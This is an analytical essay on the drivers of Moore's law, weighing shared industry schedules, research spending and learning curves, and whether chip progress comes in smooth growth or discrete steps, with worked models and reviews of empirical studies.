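Firms that prefer different dates have a reason to compete over who writes the schedule. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, describes the history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel in roughly these terms. In his account, Moore designed the law as a tool to drive his own engineers, sell chips and beat other chipmakers. Intel could stay on the curve only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up the national and international roadmaps to control the direction and timing of the industry's research.

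In Brock's account, members of the industry agree on a pace because a common pace helps all of them, while in Lécuyer's, Intel gets the other firms to adopt the pace that suits it. Either way, everyone prepares for the same date, so the regularity of the generations is not evidence for one account over the other. The accounts differ over why the industry settled on that date and what would happen if Intel lost its lead. If Lécuyer is right, the schedule should weaken once Intel can no longer keep to it or no longer gains from it. A similar question arises today about Nvidia, whose announced timetable for AI chips gives makers of memory and servers a date to aim for.

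Lécuyer cites Moore's papers, interviews with former Intel managers and an oral history of Paolo Gargini, the Intel executive who chaired the ITRS. These are good evidence of what Intel's leaders were trying to do, but weaker evidence of how much their efforts changed the pace, because people who run a campaign tend to think it worked. Moore also described the origin of the forecast differently, saying in an interview that his 1965 article was meant to show the cheapest way of making chips and that its wider implications surprised him. He could still have turned the forecast into a competitive tool later, which is the more important part of Lécuyer's argument.

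Intel's position also makes it harder to separate the effect of expectations from the effect of money. A large chipmaker can announce that it will want new machines in 24 months, but suppliers have more reason to believe it if it orders the machines. The order changes what suppliers expect and also helps pay for the work.

### Shleifer's model of delayed innovation

Before the semiconductor industry had a roadmap, economists had a formal model in which expectations delay innovation. *Implementation Cycles* (Shleifer, 1986) models an economy in which firms in different sectors make inventions at different times but bring them into use together. Firms wait for a boom, when customers have more to spend, and the boom happens because so many firms put their inventions into use at once.

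The mechanism depends on imitation. Competitors soon copy an invention, so a firm wants its brief period of profit to fall in a good year. Suppose half the firms invent in odd years and half in even years, and each firm gets one year of profit. That profit is $10 million in an ordinary year and $13 million in a year when both halves launch. The interest rate is 5%.

A firm with an invention in an odd year can launch now or wait until next year. If it expects a boom next year, waiting is worth $12.4 million in today's money (13/1.05), so it waits. If it expects an ordinary year, waiting is worth only $9.5 million, so it launches immediately. No single firm is large enough to cause or prevent a boom, but when all firms expect one, they wait for it and their launches produce it. If none expects one, they launch as their inventions arrive and no boom occurs. Firms could just as well coordinate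 on booms in odd years.

Shleifer shows that such an economy can have several equilibria, and that entrepreneurs' expectations determine which one occurs. Some equilibria are better for everyone than others, and the most profitable one is not necessarily the most efficient. The same applies to the coordination game, except that firms there wait for one another's products, while firms in Shleifer's economy wait until customers are richer.

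Applied to chips, the model shows that a launch date can be a bad guide to when the technology was ready, because inventions can arrive smoothly while products appear in bursts. A historian who saw only the products might conclude that engineers had made several breakthroughs in the same year, when some had come earlier and firms had held them back.

The model gives less support to the claim that expectations set the long-run rate. In the model, expectations affect when firms launch inventions but not how often inventions arrive. A firm that waits for a boom catches up when it launches. If chip research likewise continues while factories wait, a late generation should be followed by a larger improvement or a shorter wait, and the average rate should barely change.

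Delay lowers the average rate if work on the next generation cannot really begin until the current one is in production. This could happen because engineers learn from making the current chips, or because sales of those chips pay for the next round of research. The growth figures from the coordination game rest on a similar assumption, since the 18 months restarted at every launch. Shleifer's paper contains a version of this effect, in which a government that smooths out booms can stop technological progress if firms need a large boom to cover the fixed costs of innovation.

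### A staircase model

A simple illustrative model, not fitted to data, connects an expected growth rate to the size and timing of upgrades. Suppose everyone expects performance to follow an exponential path with doubling time D. The product on sale stays the same between upgrades, so it falls further behind the path. Firms upgrade when expected performance is S times the product's performance, and the upgrade brings the product back up to the path.

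Rearranging the earlier formula for the doubling time gives the wait:

W = D × log₂(S).

The table gives the wait for several gaps on two expected paths.

| Gap that triggers an upgrade | Wait if the path doubles every 2 years | Wait if the path doubles every 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| **1.5x** | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| **2x** | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| **2.5x** | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| **4x** | 4 years | 3 years |
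| **Average growth in every case** | 41% a year | 59% a year |

Memory chips resembled the bottom right of the table for a long time. Their capacity quadrupled about every three years, from 4 to 16 to 64 kilobits and onwards. The factor of four had an engineering reason. These chips received the row and the column of a memory cell one after the other through the same pins, so one extra pin doubled both the rows and the columns. The agreement with the formula is no evidence for the model, because any process that quadruples capacity every three years gives the same numbers.

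The model makes a testable prediction about delays. For example, the path might double every two years while firms upgrade by 2x each time. If one generation arrives in year 3 instead of year 2, the path is by then 2.8 times as high as the old product, so the new one starts out 1.4x behind. The gap reaches 2x a year later, so the next upgrade is due in year 4, as it would have been without the delay. If instead each generation simply needs two years of engineering after the last one, the next upgrade comes in year 5 and every later date also slips by a year.

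Upgrades that are too small have a similar effect. If engineers manage only 1.6x instead of 2x, the product is still 1.25x behind the expected path, and the next upgrade is due in about 1.4 years instead of two. Firms following an expected path would therefore try to catch up after a disappointment. They might not succeed, and after a long delay they might lower their expectations, in which case later dates would slip just as they do on the engineering account. Telling the two accounts apart requires a record of what firms expected at the time, which the old roadmaps provide.

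### Where the rate comes from

In the staircase model, the gap S affects the size of the steps and the waits between them, but it cancels out of the average growth rate, which is 2^(1/D) for any step size. The expected rate is an input to the model, and the average growth rate equals it. Critics can fairly ask why firms expected a doubling every two years rather than every one or every five, and the fact that other firms expected the same does not explain it.

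Moore drew his trend line through results that engineers had already achieved with the tools and budgets of the early 1960s, and nobody could plan around the line until he had drawn it. Shared expectations therefore cannot explain why the exponential began, though they may explain why a particular rate lasted after the conditions that produced it had changed.

Experience also corrects an expected rate that is badly wrong. If the expected date is too early, firms keep missing it and suppliers stop preparing for it. If the date is much too late, someone can make money by moving earlier. Moore's 1975 revision corrected a rate that was too fast, but he made it before firms started missing dates, and for a technological reason, the shrinking amount of wasted space on chips.

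Denning and Lewis object that consensus has never produced a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon. This objection is much weaker against this version of the view. Nobody could build such a car at a profit by any date, so carmakers have no dates to choose from. Shared expectations can determine the date only when technology and demand make several dates possible.

How much expectations explain therefore depends on how wide the range is. In the game it ran from 18 to 36 months, and expectations decided whether density grew 26% or 59% a year. If the real range had been 23 to 25 months, they could have moved growth only between about 39% and 44%, and a forecaster could safely ignore them. The historical record matters here for what it shows about the industry's slack, meaning the gap between the pace it kept and the fastest pace it could profitably have kept. That slack might show up, for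 example, in the shortening of generations in the 1990s.

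## The view that spending and experience set the pace

In the coordination game, no firm could be ready in under 18 months, however much it spent. People who think the pace of progress depends on spending would reject that assumption. In their view, a firm can get a better chip sooner by hiring more engineers, buying better equipment, or making more chips and learning from the failures.

### Moore's cost curve

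Moore's 1965 article was mainly an argument about cost. A chip with more components costs little more to process and package, so for simple circuits the cost per component is almost inversely proportional to the number of components. But each added component makes a fatal defect more likely, which lowers the yield (the share of chips that work), and the maker has to recover the cost of the defective chips from the working ones. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components.

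A simple model shows what moves this minimum. Suppose a chip costs C to make whether or not it works, and that the yield for a chip with n components is e^(−n/N), where N is larger for a cleaner process. The cost per working component is then

C × e^(n/N) / n,

which is lowest when n = N. If the maker halves the rate of defects, N doubles, the cheapest chip has twice as many components, and each component costs half as much.

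According to Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, the cost per component was lowest at about ten components per chip in 1962. By 1965 the minimum was at 50, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. In the simple model, a 20-fold increase in N would cut the cost per component 20-fold, so his forecast allows for chips that cost about twice as much to make.

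Sceptics in the 1960s calculated that if only one transistor in five works, a circuit of eight should work about 2.6 times in a million. That assumes each transistor fails independently, and by 1965 ordinary circuits already had yields comparable with those of single transistors. Moore thought manufacturers could raise yields "as high as is economically justified" through engineering effort, without new fundamental research. Manufacturers had not done so because the package cost far more than the silicon inside it. So firms could achieve at least this part of progress by spending money, and would do so when it was profitable.

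In 2006 Moore explained why fitting more transistors into the same area had remained profitable. He compared chipmaking to selling real estate, at a price that had stayed near a billion dollars an acre throughout his career. A firm that fits twice as many transistors on an acre of silicon halves the cost of each, so a firm that falls behind has to spend more per transistor than its competitors.

### Wright's law and Sahal's result

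In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. As a formula,

cost = B × x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so w = 0.32 means a fall of about 20% per doubling. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. Labour has more to gain from this than materials do. Wright's figure for raw materials was a fall of only about 5% per doubling, according to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019).

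Wright's law doesn't mention time, but Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that it can produce an exponential decline over time anyway. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

cost = B × A^(−w) × e^(−wgt),

which is an exponential fall at the rate m = wg. If cumulative production doubles every year and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls 20% a year and halves about every 3.1 years. Anyone who plotted it against the calendar would see a version of Moore's law.

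Chips came close to this case. Moore recalled a period in the 1970s when the industry more than doubled its cumulative output of transistors every year. If cumulative output doubles every year, a learning effect that cuts costs by 29% per doubling is enough to halve them every two years.

The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every year, so that the latest year's output is half the total. If annual output then stays flat for ten years, the total grows sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls 44% over those ten years. A forecaster who extended the old trend over time would predict a fall of 89%.

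### A test on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors and memory chips to aluminium and beer. They had between 10 and 39 years of data on the cost and production of each. They used hindcasting, in which they chose a past year, fitted each law to the data before it, forecast the cost in later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible pair of forecast and target years gave 37,745 forecast errors.

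| Law | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Wright** | Cumulative production | Best forecasts overall |
| **Wright, lagged** | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| **Moore** | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long range, on the border of statistical significance |
| **Goddard** | Annual production | Largest errors at short range |
| **Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen** | Annual and cumulative production | Errors grow fastest with time |
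| **Nordhaus** | Time and cumulative production | Fits the past well but forecasts badly, so dropped from the comparison |

The differences between the laws were small. In the statistical model that Nagy and colleagues fitted to the errors, all five remaining laws were typically off by about 10% after one year and by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 after ten. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. Wright's narrow lead also needs discounting, because his law gives the cost at a stated level of production, which a real forecaster would have to predict too.

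Sahal's result explains the near tie. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the values of w that Nagy and colleagues measured clustered around m/g, as his formula requires. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law badly overpredicts or underpredicts, the other usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount. The near tie is therefore not evidence that experience matters as much as time. Nagy and colleagues wrote that telling the laws apart would require enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, which their database did not contain.

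### Does making more cause the cost to fall?

Prices could fit Wright's law perfectly even if falling prices were driving production rather than the reverse, because people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Suppose producers learn nothing from experience, the price falls steadily for some unrelated reason, and sales quadruple whenever the price halves. Each doubling of sales then goes with a price fall of 29%, and the data show a textbook learning curve. This is a serious worry for chips, since Moore credited much of the industry's progress to a "fantastically elastic market".

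A mixture of the two causes is just as misleading. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* reports the economist William Nordhaus's argument that estimates of learning are generally too high when they leave out innovation from elsewhere. Suppose cost falls 20% a year while cumulative production doubles every year, but half of the fall in cost (in logarithms) would have happened without any production. A fit to Wright's law still gives a 20% fall per doubling, although production accounts for only about 11%. A government that subsidised production based on the 20% figure would get a smaller fall in cost than it expected.

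War production helps show whether making more of something lowers its cost, because armies did not order more tanks in response to lower prices. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production in the Second World War, which rose steeply and then fell, so output, experience and time did not all move together. They found that experience and a time trend unrelated to it contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

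This is the best evidence here that buying more of something makes it cheaper, and that buying accounts for only about half of the fall in cost. It is less clear how far this applies to chips, because the war lasted a few years, while Moore's law spans many changes of design and manufacturing process.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) compared 28 fields of technology in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* and found that performance rose exponentially with time in all of them. Performance tracked the number of patents equally well in fewer than half of the fields, and it rose exponentially even where patents did not. They concluded that experience curves suit a single design in one factory, while Moore's law better describes long-run progress across many designs. But patents are a poor measure of effort because firms also file them for legal reasons, so a weak link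 with patents does not rule out a strong link with spending.

### Eighteen times the research

For Moore's law itself there is a more direct measure. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years since 1971, and estimated how many researchers this took. In their 2017 working paper, they started with the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of such people the money could have hired. Spending on laboratory equipment therefore counts as if it were extra staff.

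Research effort on this measure rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. Growth stayed the same, so each unit of effort produced an eighteenth as much growth. The rise is 8-fold if a firm's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and 26-fold if research is defined more broadly. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold rise, but this mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since in 1971 the company was three years old and accounted for 0.4% of the total.

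If the data omit some early research, they would overstate the increase in research effort. Bloom and colleagues tried to limit this problem by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Their assumption of constant growth is less worrying, because if Moore's law has slowed, research productivity has fallen even more than they estimated.

An 18-fold increase is hard to reconcile with any theory in which progress happens by itself, since firms spent more and more on each doubling. But the result does not establish that spending set the pace.

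### The cost of a factory

Factories have also become more expensive. Denning and Lewis cite a four-year doubling in their cost, which *The real cost of sequencing* calls Rock's law, after the investor Arthur Rock. Moore gave equipment as an example. A typical machine cost $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected one to cost $12 million by the late 1990s, a doubling about every three years. The later machine handled no more wafers (the discs of silicon from which makers cut chips) per hour, although each wafer had 16 times the area.

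Factory costs affect how quickly a firm has to shrink its transistors. Under Rock's law, the cost of a new factory doubles every four years. If each new factory processes the same area of silicon per week as the last and transistor density doubles every two years, the factory cost per transistor halves every four years. If density doubles every three years, that cost takes twelve years to halve, and if density doubles every four years, it never falls. If the industry slowed down while factory costs kept rising at the old rate, it would soon lose its reason to build new factories.

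In 1995 Moore thought rising capital costs would soon squeeze the industry. New plants were starting to cost more than $2 billion, and capital costs were rising far faster than revenue. Revenue could not keep up for long, because even on its existing trend the industry would make up 1% of the world economy by about 2005, 10% by 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century. He concluded that "the rate of technological progress is going to be controlled from financial realities".

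New process generations arrived faster in the following years, so the limit was further off than Moore feared. Factory costs may also have grown more slowly than Rock's law predicts. Samsung announced a $14 billion plant in 2015, up from Moore's figure of $2 billion 20 years earlier. That is a doubling about every seven years, even without adjusting for inflation or the size of the plants. Rising costs did reduce the number of competitors. In 2008, SPIE's *Fab Future* counted probably five companies with both the desire and the money to build a next-generation factory.

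### Does money set the pace, or the pace set the budget?

The steady progress and the 18-fold rise in research effort are consistent with two explanations. Firms may have spent what their sales allowed and made whatever progress that paid for, or they may have taken the next target date as given and spent whatever was needed to meet it.

There is good evidence that some spending followed the schedule. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treat the doubling of density as a target. Moore wrote in 2006 that equipment costs were still outpacing revenue, but that firms had to stay at the leading edge anyway because falling behind was "competitively catastrophic". According to a retrospective from the Electrochemical Society, the accuracy of Moore's law mattered less to investors and managers than its value as a predictable business model, which gave people confidence in the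 industry's future.

The steadiness of the trend also seems at first to favour this reading. For more than 40 years, research effort grew just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which would be surprising if budgets set the pace but not if firms were spending to meet a date.

But the coincidence is smaller than it looks. If each gain makes the next one harder to find, a burst of spending speeds up progress only until the easier ideas are used up. So when research effort grows at a steady rate, progress will also settle at a steady rate, without anyone aiming for it.

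This account still requires steady growth in effort, but the industry's income was not steady. Moore's plot of revenue has bumps that are missing from his plot of transistors shipped. This is some evidence against the idea that money sets the pace from year to year. It is weaker evidence against the idea over longer periods, because firms can protect research in a bad year and research spending takes years to affect products.

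Better evidence would come from generations that differed in difficulty. A hard generation should arrive on time but cost more if the schedule sets the pace, and arrive late at about the usual cost if the budget does. A sudden change in funding unrelated to the progress of chip research would also help, such as a recession that cut research while the published roadmap stayed the same, or a large government subsidy. If the dates of new generations shifted a few years after the funding changed, that would mean funding determined them. A change in the roadmap that came before any change in budgets would instead point to expectations.

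Both readings can be true at different times. A firm can spend what it takes to meet a target date while it has the money, but it has to postpone the date when the money runs out. The 18-fold rise occurred while funding kept growing, so it is not evidence of what happens when that growth stops.

### If spending stops growing

The commenter on Nesov's essay feared that efficiency gains might all but stop once chip sales levelled off, but the evidence from research effort doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A flat budget still pays for as many researchers as last year, though not for the extra staff who used to make up for the growing difficulty of the research.

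Research effort that grows 18-fold in 43 years rises about 14% over each two-year doubling of density. Suppose, for illustration, that this is because each doubling takes 14% more work than the last. If effort were then held flat, the next four doublings would take about 2.1, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2 years. Density would be 14 times as high after ten years, compared with 32 times on the old trend, and about 80 times as high after 20 years, compared with about 1,000. If effort instead fell by half, each of these doublings would take twice as long.

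The slowdown is sharper under Wright's law. In the earlier example, ten years of flat output cut cost by 44%, less than a factor of two, instead of the trend's 89%, a factor of more than nine. Both calculations use invented or simplified inputs, but they suggest that a forecaster should ask what levels off. Flat research budgets slow progress gradually, while flat production slows it at once if progress depends on learning from production.

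Even if chip research depends on spending, the money need not come from AI. Sales of phones and other products also fund better manufacturing processes, so these could keep improving through an AI slump, though more slowly if AI chips had become the main source of funds. The price of computation can also fall for reasons that have little to do with research. Competition could force a dominant chip designer to accept smaller profits, which would cut prices once but not every year. Cheaper buildings, cooling and networks would lower the cost of a data centre even if chips did not improve.

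Another reply is that advances in chips lag the investment behind them by years, so most of the benefit of the present boom in AI spending may still be to come. For example, Moore said in 2006 that Intel's researchers could see what they would do for the next four generations, or about eight years at two years per generation. He also described the industry's work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers first used in mass production more than ten years later.

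In the calculation with flat research effort, a five-year lag would keep density growing at the old pace for five more years. After ten years, density would be about 25 times its starting level instead of 14 times. The lag only postpones the slowdown, though, and a slump in research spending in the early 2030s would slow density growth later in that decade, perhaps after spending had recovered.

The reply also depends on the assumption that extra money speeds up chip research. If firms were already spending what the schedule required, the boom may mostly have raised profits and the number of chips sold. The gains made so far are weak evidence either way because of the lag.

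## Is progress a smooth curve or a series of steps?

A forecaster who needs a figure for a particular year has to know both the average pace of progress and whether hardware improves a little every year or stands still and then jumps. Progress looks smooth on the usual charts. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) plots the transistor counts of processors from 1971 to 2021 and describes the trend as a doubling about every two years. But 50 years at that rate is 25 doublings, so a two-year standstill followed by a sudden doubling would appear as a step only 4% of the chart's height. The chart also shows only the highest count in each year.

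### The Step And Wait model

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, started from the opposite assumption. In their Step And Wait model, or SAW, a technology's performance stays flat, jumps and then stays flat again. The model forecasts the size of each jump separately from the wait before it. It measures steps in natural logarithms, so a doubling is a step of 0.69:

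expected step = M × λ × e^(rT + δ₁Y₁ + δ₂Y₂ + …)

expected wait = K × μ × e^(sJ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …)

M and K are the same for every technology, while λ and μ vary by technology. A technology with a small λ tends to improve in small steps, and one with a large μ tends to have long waits between steps. T is the wait before the step, and J is the size of the step before the wait. If r is positive, longer waits lead to larger steps. The Xs and Ys are other facts about the technology, such as how many rival technologies it has, and the model estimates how much each matters. Actual steps and waits vary around these averages according to gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative.

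A technology with only two or three past steps gives little evidence about its own λ, so the model also uses the others. If we ignore the Xs and Ys and set r to zero, its forecast becomes a weighted average:

next step = (n × own average + c × average for all technologies) / (n + c),

where n is the number of steps so far and the data determine c. Suppose c is 3, the average step for all technologies is 0.5, and one technology has taken three steps averaging 0.9. The forecast for its next step is 0.7. After 12 such steps it would be 0.82, and for a technology with no history it would be 0.5. The model forecasts waits in the same way and then puts the waits and steps end to end to make a staircase.

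Sood and colleagues collected data on six markets: outdoor lighting, desktop memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year, measured in units such as lumens per watt for lamps or bytes per square inch for memory. They counted any improvement, however small, as a step. They had usable records for 804 of 901 technology-years and tested the model on 25 technologies, after dropping one with a single observation.

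### The forecasting contest

For each technology, Sood and colleagues hid the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them from the earlier years. They fitted SAW to the other 24 technologies, then added the earlier data for the one they were forecasting. They compared SAW with eight rival models, whose curves they made pass through the last known data point, which generally improved those models' forecasts. The table gives the median error with and without extra facts, such as the technology's year of introduction.

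| Model | Path it assumes | Error without extra facts | Error with extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAW** | Steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| **No change** | Flat | 0.24 | – |
| **Gupta** (from a model of when shoppers buy and how much) | Steps | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| **Logistic** | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| **Bass** (from the spread of new products) | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| **Gompertz** (from human mortality) | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
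| **Tobit II** (chance of a step each year) | Steps | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| **Exponential** (Moore's law at any rate) | Steady growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| **Regression on yearly changes** | Irregular | – | 0.55 |

The errors are on the same logarithmic scale as the steps, so an error of 0.20 means the forecast is wrong by about 22%, and an error of 0.45 means it is wrong by about 57%.

SAW predicted best, but only slightly better than the forecast of no change, at 0.20 against 0.24. The no-change forecast also beat every smooth curve that used no extra information. The typical technology in this sample barely improved in five years, so models that predicted little improvement did well.

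The results for single technologies support the same conclusion. SAW ranked first or tied for first on ten of the 25 technologies, and on five of those ten its error was zero to two decimal places. For each of these five, its average predicted wait for a step was longer than the five-year test, so it probably forecast no step and none occurred. A forecast of no change would have done just as well. On a second measure, which divides each error by the level of performance, SAW with extra facts only tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz curves, at 7%.

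The contest is therefore good evidence that many technologies go years without improving, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast when the next step will come or how large it will be.

Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies took larger steps after shorter waits. Steps were smaller and waits longer for technologies with more competitors, perhaps because the money and researchers in a market are spread across more projects. They had no data on research spending, so they could not check this explanation. "Competitors" means rival technologies, such as plasma and liquid-crystal displays, so the result does not imply that chips would improve more slowly if more firms made them.

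Across the 25 technologies, longer waits tended to go with smaller steps (a correlation of −0.32). The staircase model of shared expectations predicts that a longer wait leads to a larger step, but only for products following the same path, so comparing different technologies, such as light bulbs and optical fibre, cannot test that prediction.

### From lamps to chips

None of the 25 technologies is a processor, and some are very different from one. The table shows how much the typical steps and waits differed, and the errors of SAW and the exponential curve when both used the extra facts.

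| Technology | Typical step | Typical wait | SAW error | Exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incandescent lamps** | 1.12x | 19.7 years | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Magnetic storage** | 1.42x | 1.25 years | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| **Semiconductor memory** | 2.5x | 5 years | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| **Wireless data transfer** | 6.2x | 2.7 years | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Fibre optics** | 8.9x | 1.9 years | 1.21 | 0.77 |

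The lamps are a poor guide to chips. A mature product like a lamp can go two decades without a better version, but no generation of chips has gone that long. Magnetic storage is a closer match because it improved quickly for a long time, and the staircase model predicted its progress only slightly better than the smooth curve did. When steps come every 15 months, a five-year forecast covers about four of them, so their exact dates hardly matter.

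Semiconductor memory should be the best guide, but its data start in 2002. With the last five years hidden, at most three years remained to forecast from, so SAW's forecast had to be based mainly on other technologies. SAW tied with the Bass curve for the largest error of the eight models in that comparison.

Sood and colleagues also conclude that Moore's law does not hold across markets. They took the law to be a doubling every 18 months and found that almost all the technologies improved much more slowly. This shows that growth was slower than the law required, not that it wasn't exponential. A lamp that improved by exactly 1% every year would improve exponentially and still fail their test. Moore also didn't predict a doubling every 18 months, and his prediction wasn't about lamps.

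### How steady Moore's law was

The chart Moore published in 1975 joined four chips from the early 1960s to a cluster from the early 1970s, with no data points for 1965 to 1968. Factories were improving faster than designers could use the improvements, and Moore explained in 1979 that hardly any product from those years came close to the limit of what was possible. Mollick infers, in a history of the law, that Moore was plotting the frontier of what factories could make economically and left out chips that fell short of it.

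Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in two widely read articles in 1977. His label omitted Moore's restriction to "complex integrated circuits", so readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth. The chips left out of the chart would have put a dip in the line, but its depth is unknown because Mollick could not find exact counts for them.

Moore's 1975 forecast that growth would slow around 1980 also rested partly on inside knowledge. He knew that engineers were developing a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, that would use nearly all of a chip's surface. The device failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, so the slowdown came at once. Because Moore had forecast a slowdown, the law kept its reputation for accuracy, although the record now contained two different exponential growth rates.

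The quantity on the chart also kept changing. In 1965 it was the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip, and by the early 1980s it was the density of memory chips. Processors were left off the charts for a time because they held fewer transistors for their size and would have fallen below the line. By 1995 Moore was using both memory chips and processors. In Mollick's view, a series of different laws looked like one accurate law because each replaced the last as the industry changed.

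To check the later period, Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from five generations, which reached volume production between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. An exponential curve with a doubling time of 26 months accounted for 76% of the variation. He gives the growth as 31% a year, which matches that doubling time only as a continuous rate (ln 2 / 0.31 is 2.24 years, or about 27 months). Density that doubles every 26 months grows about 38% a year when compounded annually. Over 20 years, it would rise about 600-fold at that rate, compared with about 220-fold at 31% compounded annually.

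The 76% is not evidence of smooth growth, because growth in perfectly regular steps would have fitted an exponential even better. If the logarithm of density rises in n equal steps at equal intervals, a straight line fitted to it will account for 1 − 1/n² of the variation. With five steps, one for each generation in Mollick's data, that is 96%. Most of the scatter in the real data probably came from differences between chips of the same generation, which reached production in different years and had different transistor densities.

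### Waves in Intel's chips

A better test is to fit both a smooth curve and a series of steps to the same chips and compare the fits. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then from Intel. They used transistors per square millimetre because a firm can also raise the number of transistors per chip by making the chip bigger. That number doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, close to Moore's two rates. Density doubled more slowly, every 17 months at first and every 33 months later.

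They scored the models with the corrected Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. An exponential with one change of rate scored −26, two successive S-curves scored −40, and six scored −46. In the six-curve model, density rose about tenfold in roughly six years and then hardly changed for at least three. This fits the account in *The real cost of sequencing*, where a long exponential is the sum of many S-curves.

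The comparison is evidence against a steady exponential for Intel's best chips, but the number of waves is less certain. Burg and Ausubel found their starting values with a program that looked for steep rises followed by at least four nearly flat years, and they set it to favor flat stretches. Going from two waves to six also brought a much smaller improvement than going from the exponential to two waves.

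These waves don't match process generations either. A tenfold gain in density takes more than three halvings of a transistor's area, and new processes arrived every two or three years. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* measures the smallest area a transistor could occupy in each process, and finds that the first five, from 1994 to 2002, fit a doubling of density every 2.2 years. So manufacturing technology improved at a fairly regular pace during part of the period when the density of Intel's products rose in waves. Design may explain some of the difference. Memory packs more tightly than the rest of a processor, so a chip becomes denser when its designers give more of its area to memory.

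### Jumps of ten years or more

A step could also be much larger than any of these, large enough to make an established trend useless. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for such steps in the history of technology. It measures a jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous trend predicted. If a trend has been rising by two units a year and then gains 60 units in five years, it has made 30 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 25 years. The study counts discontinuities of at least 10 years and calls those of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be plainly outside it, which is a matter of judgement.

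Among 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities worth at least ten years of progress each, 39 of them large. They came from 63 events. Ten of those events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, caused discontinuities that were both large and robust. Eighteen trends had no discontinuities. The researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain discontinuities, so the 53% that did is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general.

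None of the 38 trends concerns chips or the price of computing, and the criterion could not detect ordinary steps in them anyway. If density doubles every two years on average, a doubling that arrives all at once after a two-year wait is exactly on trend, so a trend made up entirely of such steps would have no discontinuities by this criterion. A quadrupling after two years would be only two years ahead of trend. To reach the ten-year threshold, a chip would have to be 64 times as dense as its predecessor from two years before.

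*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found an average of 4.6 discontinuities in each trend that tracked a feature of single products, such as the size of the largest ship, compared with 0.7 in each of the other trends. Several broader measures, including the total capacity of transatlantic cables, were smooth. Discontinuities also often marked the start of a new growth rate. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Forecasters who assume that the old trend will resume from the higher level after a discontinuity may therefore be too cautious, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

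### Where the steps average out

Grace would expect jumpy trends in narrow categories to average out into a smooth trend for a broad one, but isn't sure that they do. This would happen, for example, if four firms each improved their product 4x every four years, with their upgrades staggered a year apart.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 1.81 | 2.83 |
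| **Year 1** | **4.00** | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| **Year 2** | 4.00 | **5.66** | 2.00 | 2.83 | 3.62 | 5.66 |
| **Year 3** | 4.00 | 5.66 | **8.00** | 2.83 | 5.12 | 8.00 |
| **Year 4** | 4.00 | 5.66 | 8.00 | **11.31** | 7.24 | 11.31 |

Each firm improves in only one year out of four, but the industry average and the best product on sale both rise 1.41x every year. If 16 firms upgraded three months apart, the average would rise about 9% every quarter, which would look like a smooth curve on most charts.

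Something similar happened with the 64-kilobit memory chip. American makers reached the market almost two years after their Japanese rivals, but the Japanese chips appeared when customers expected the new generation, so the American delay left no gap in the industry's record.

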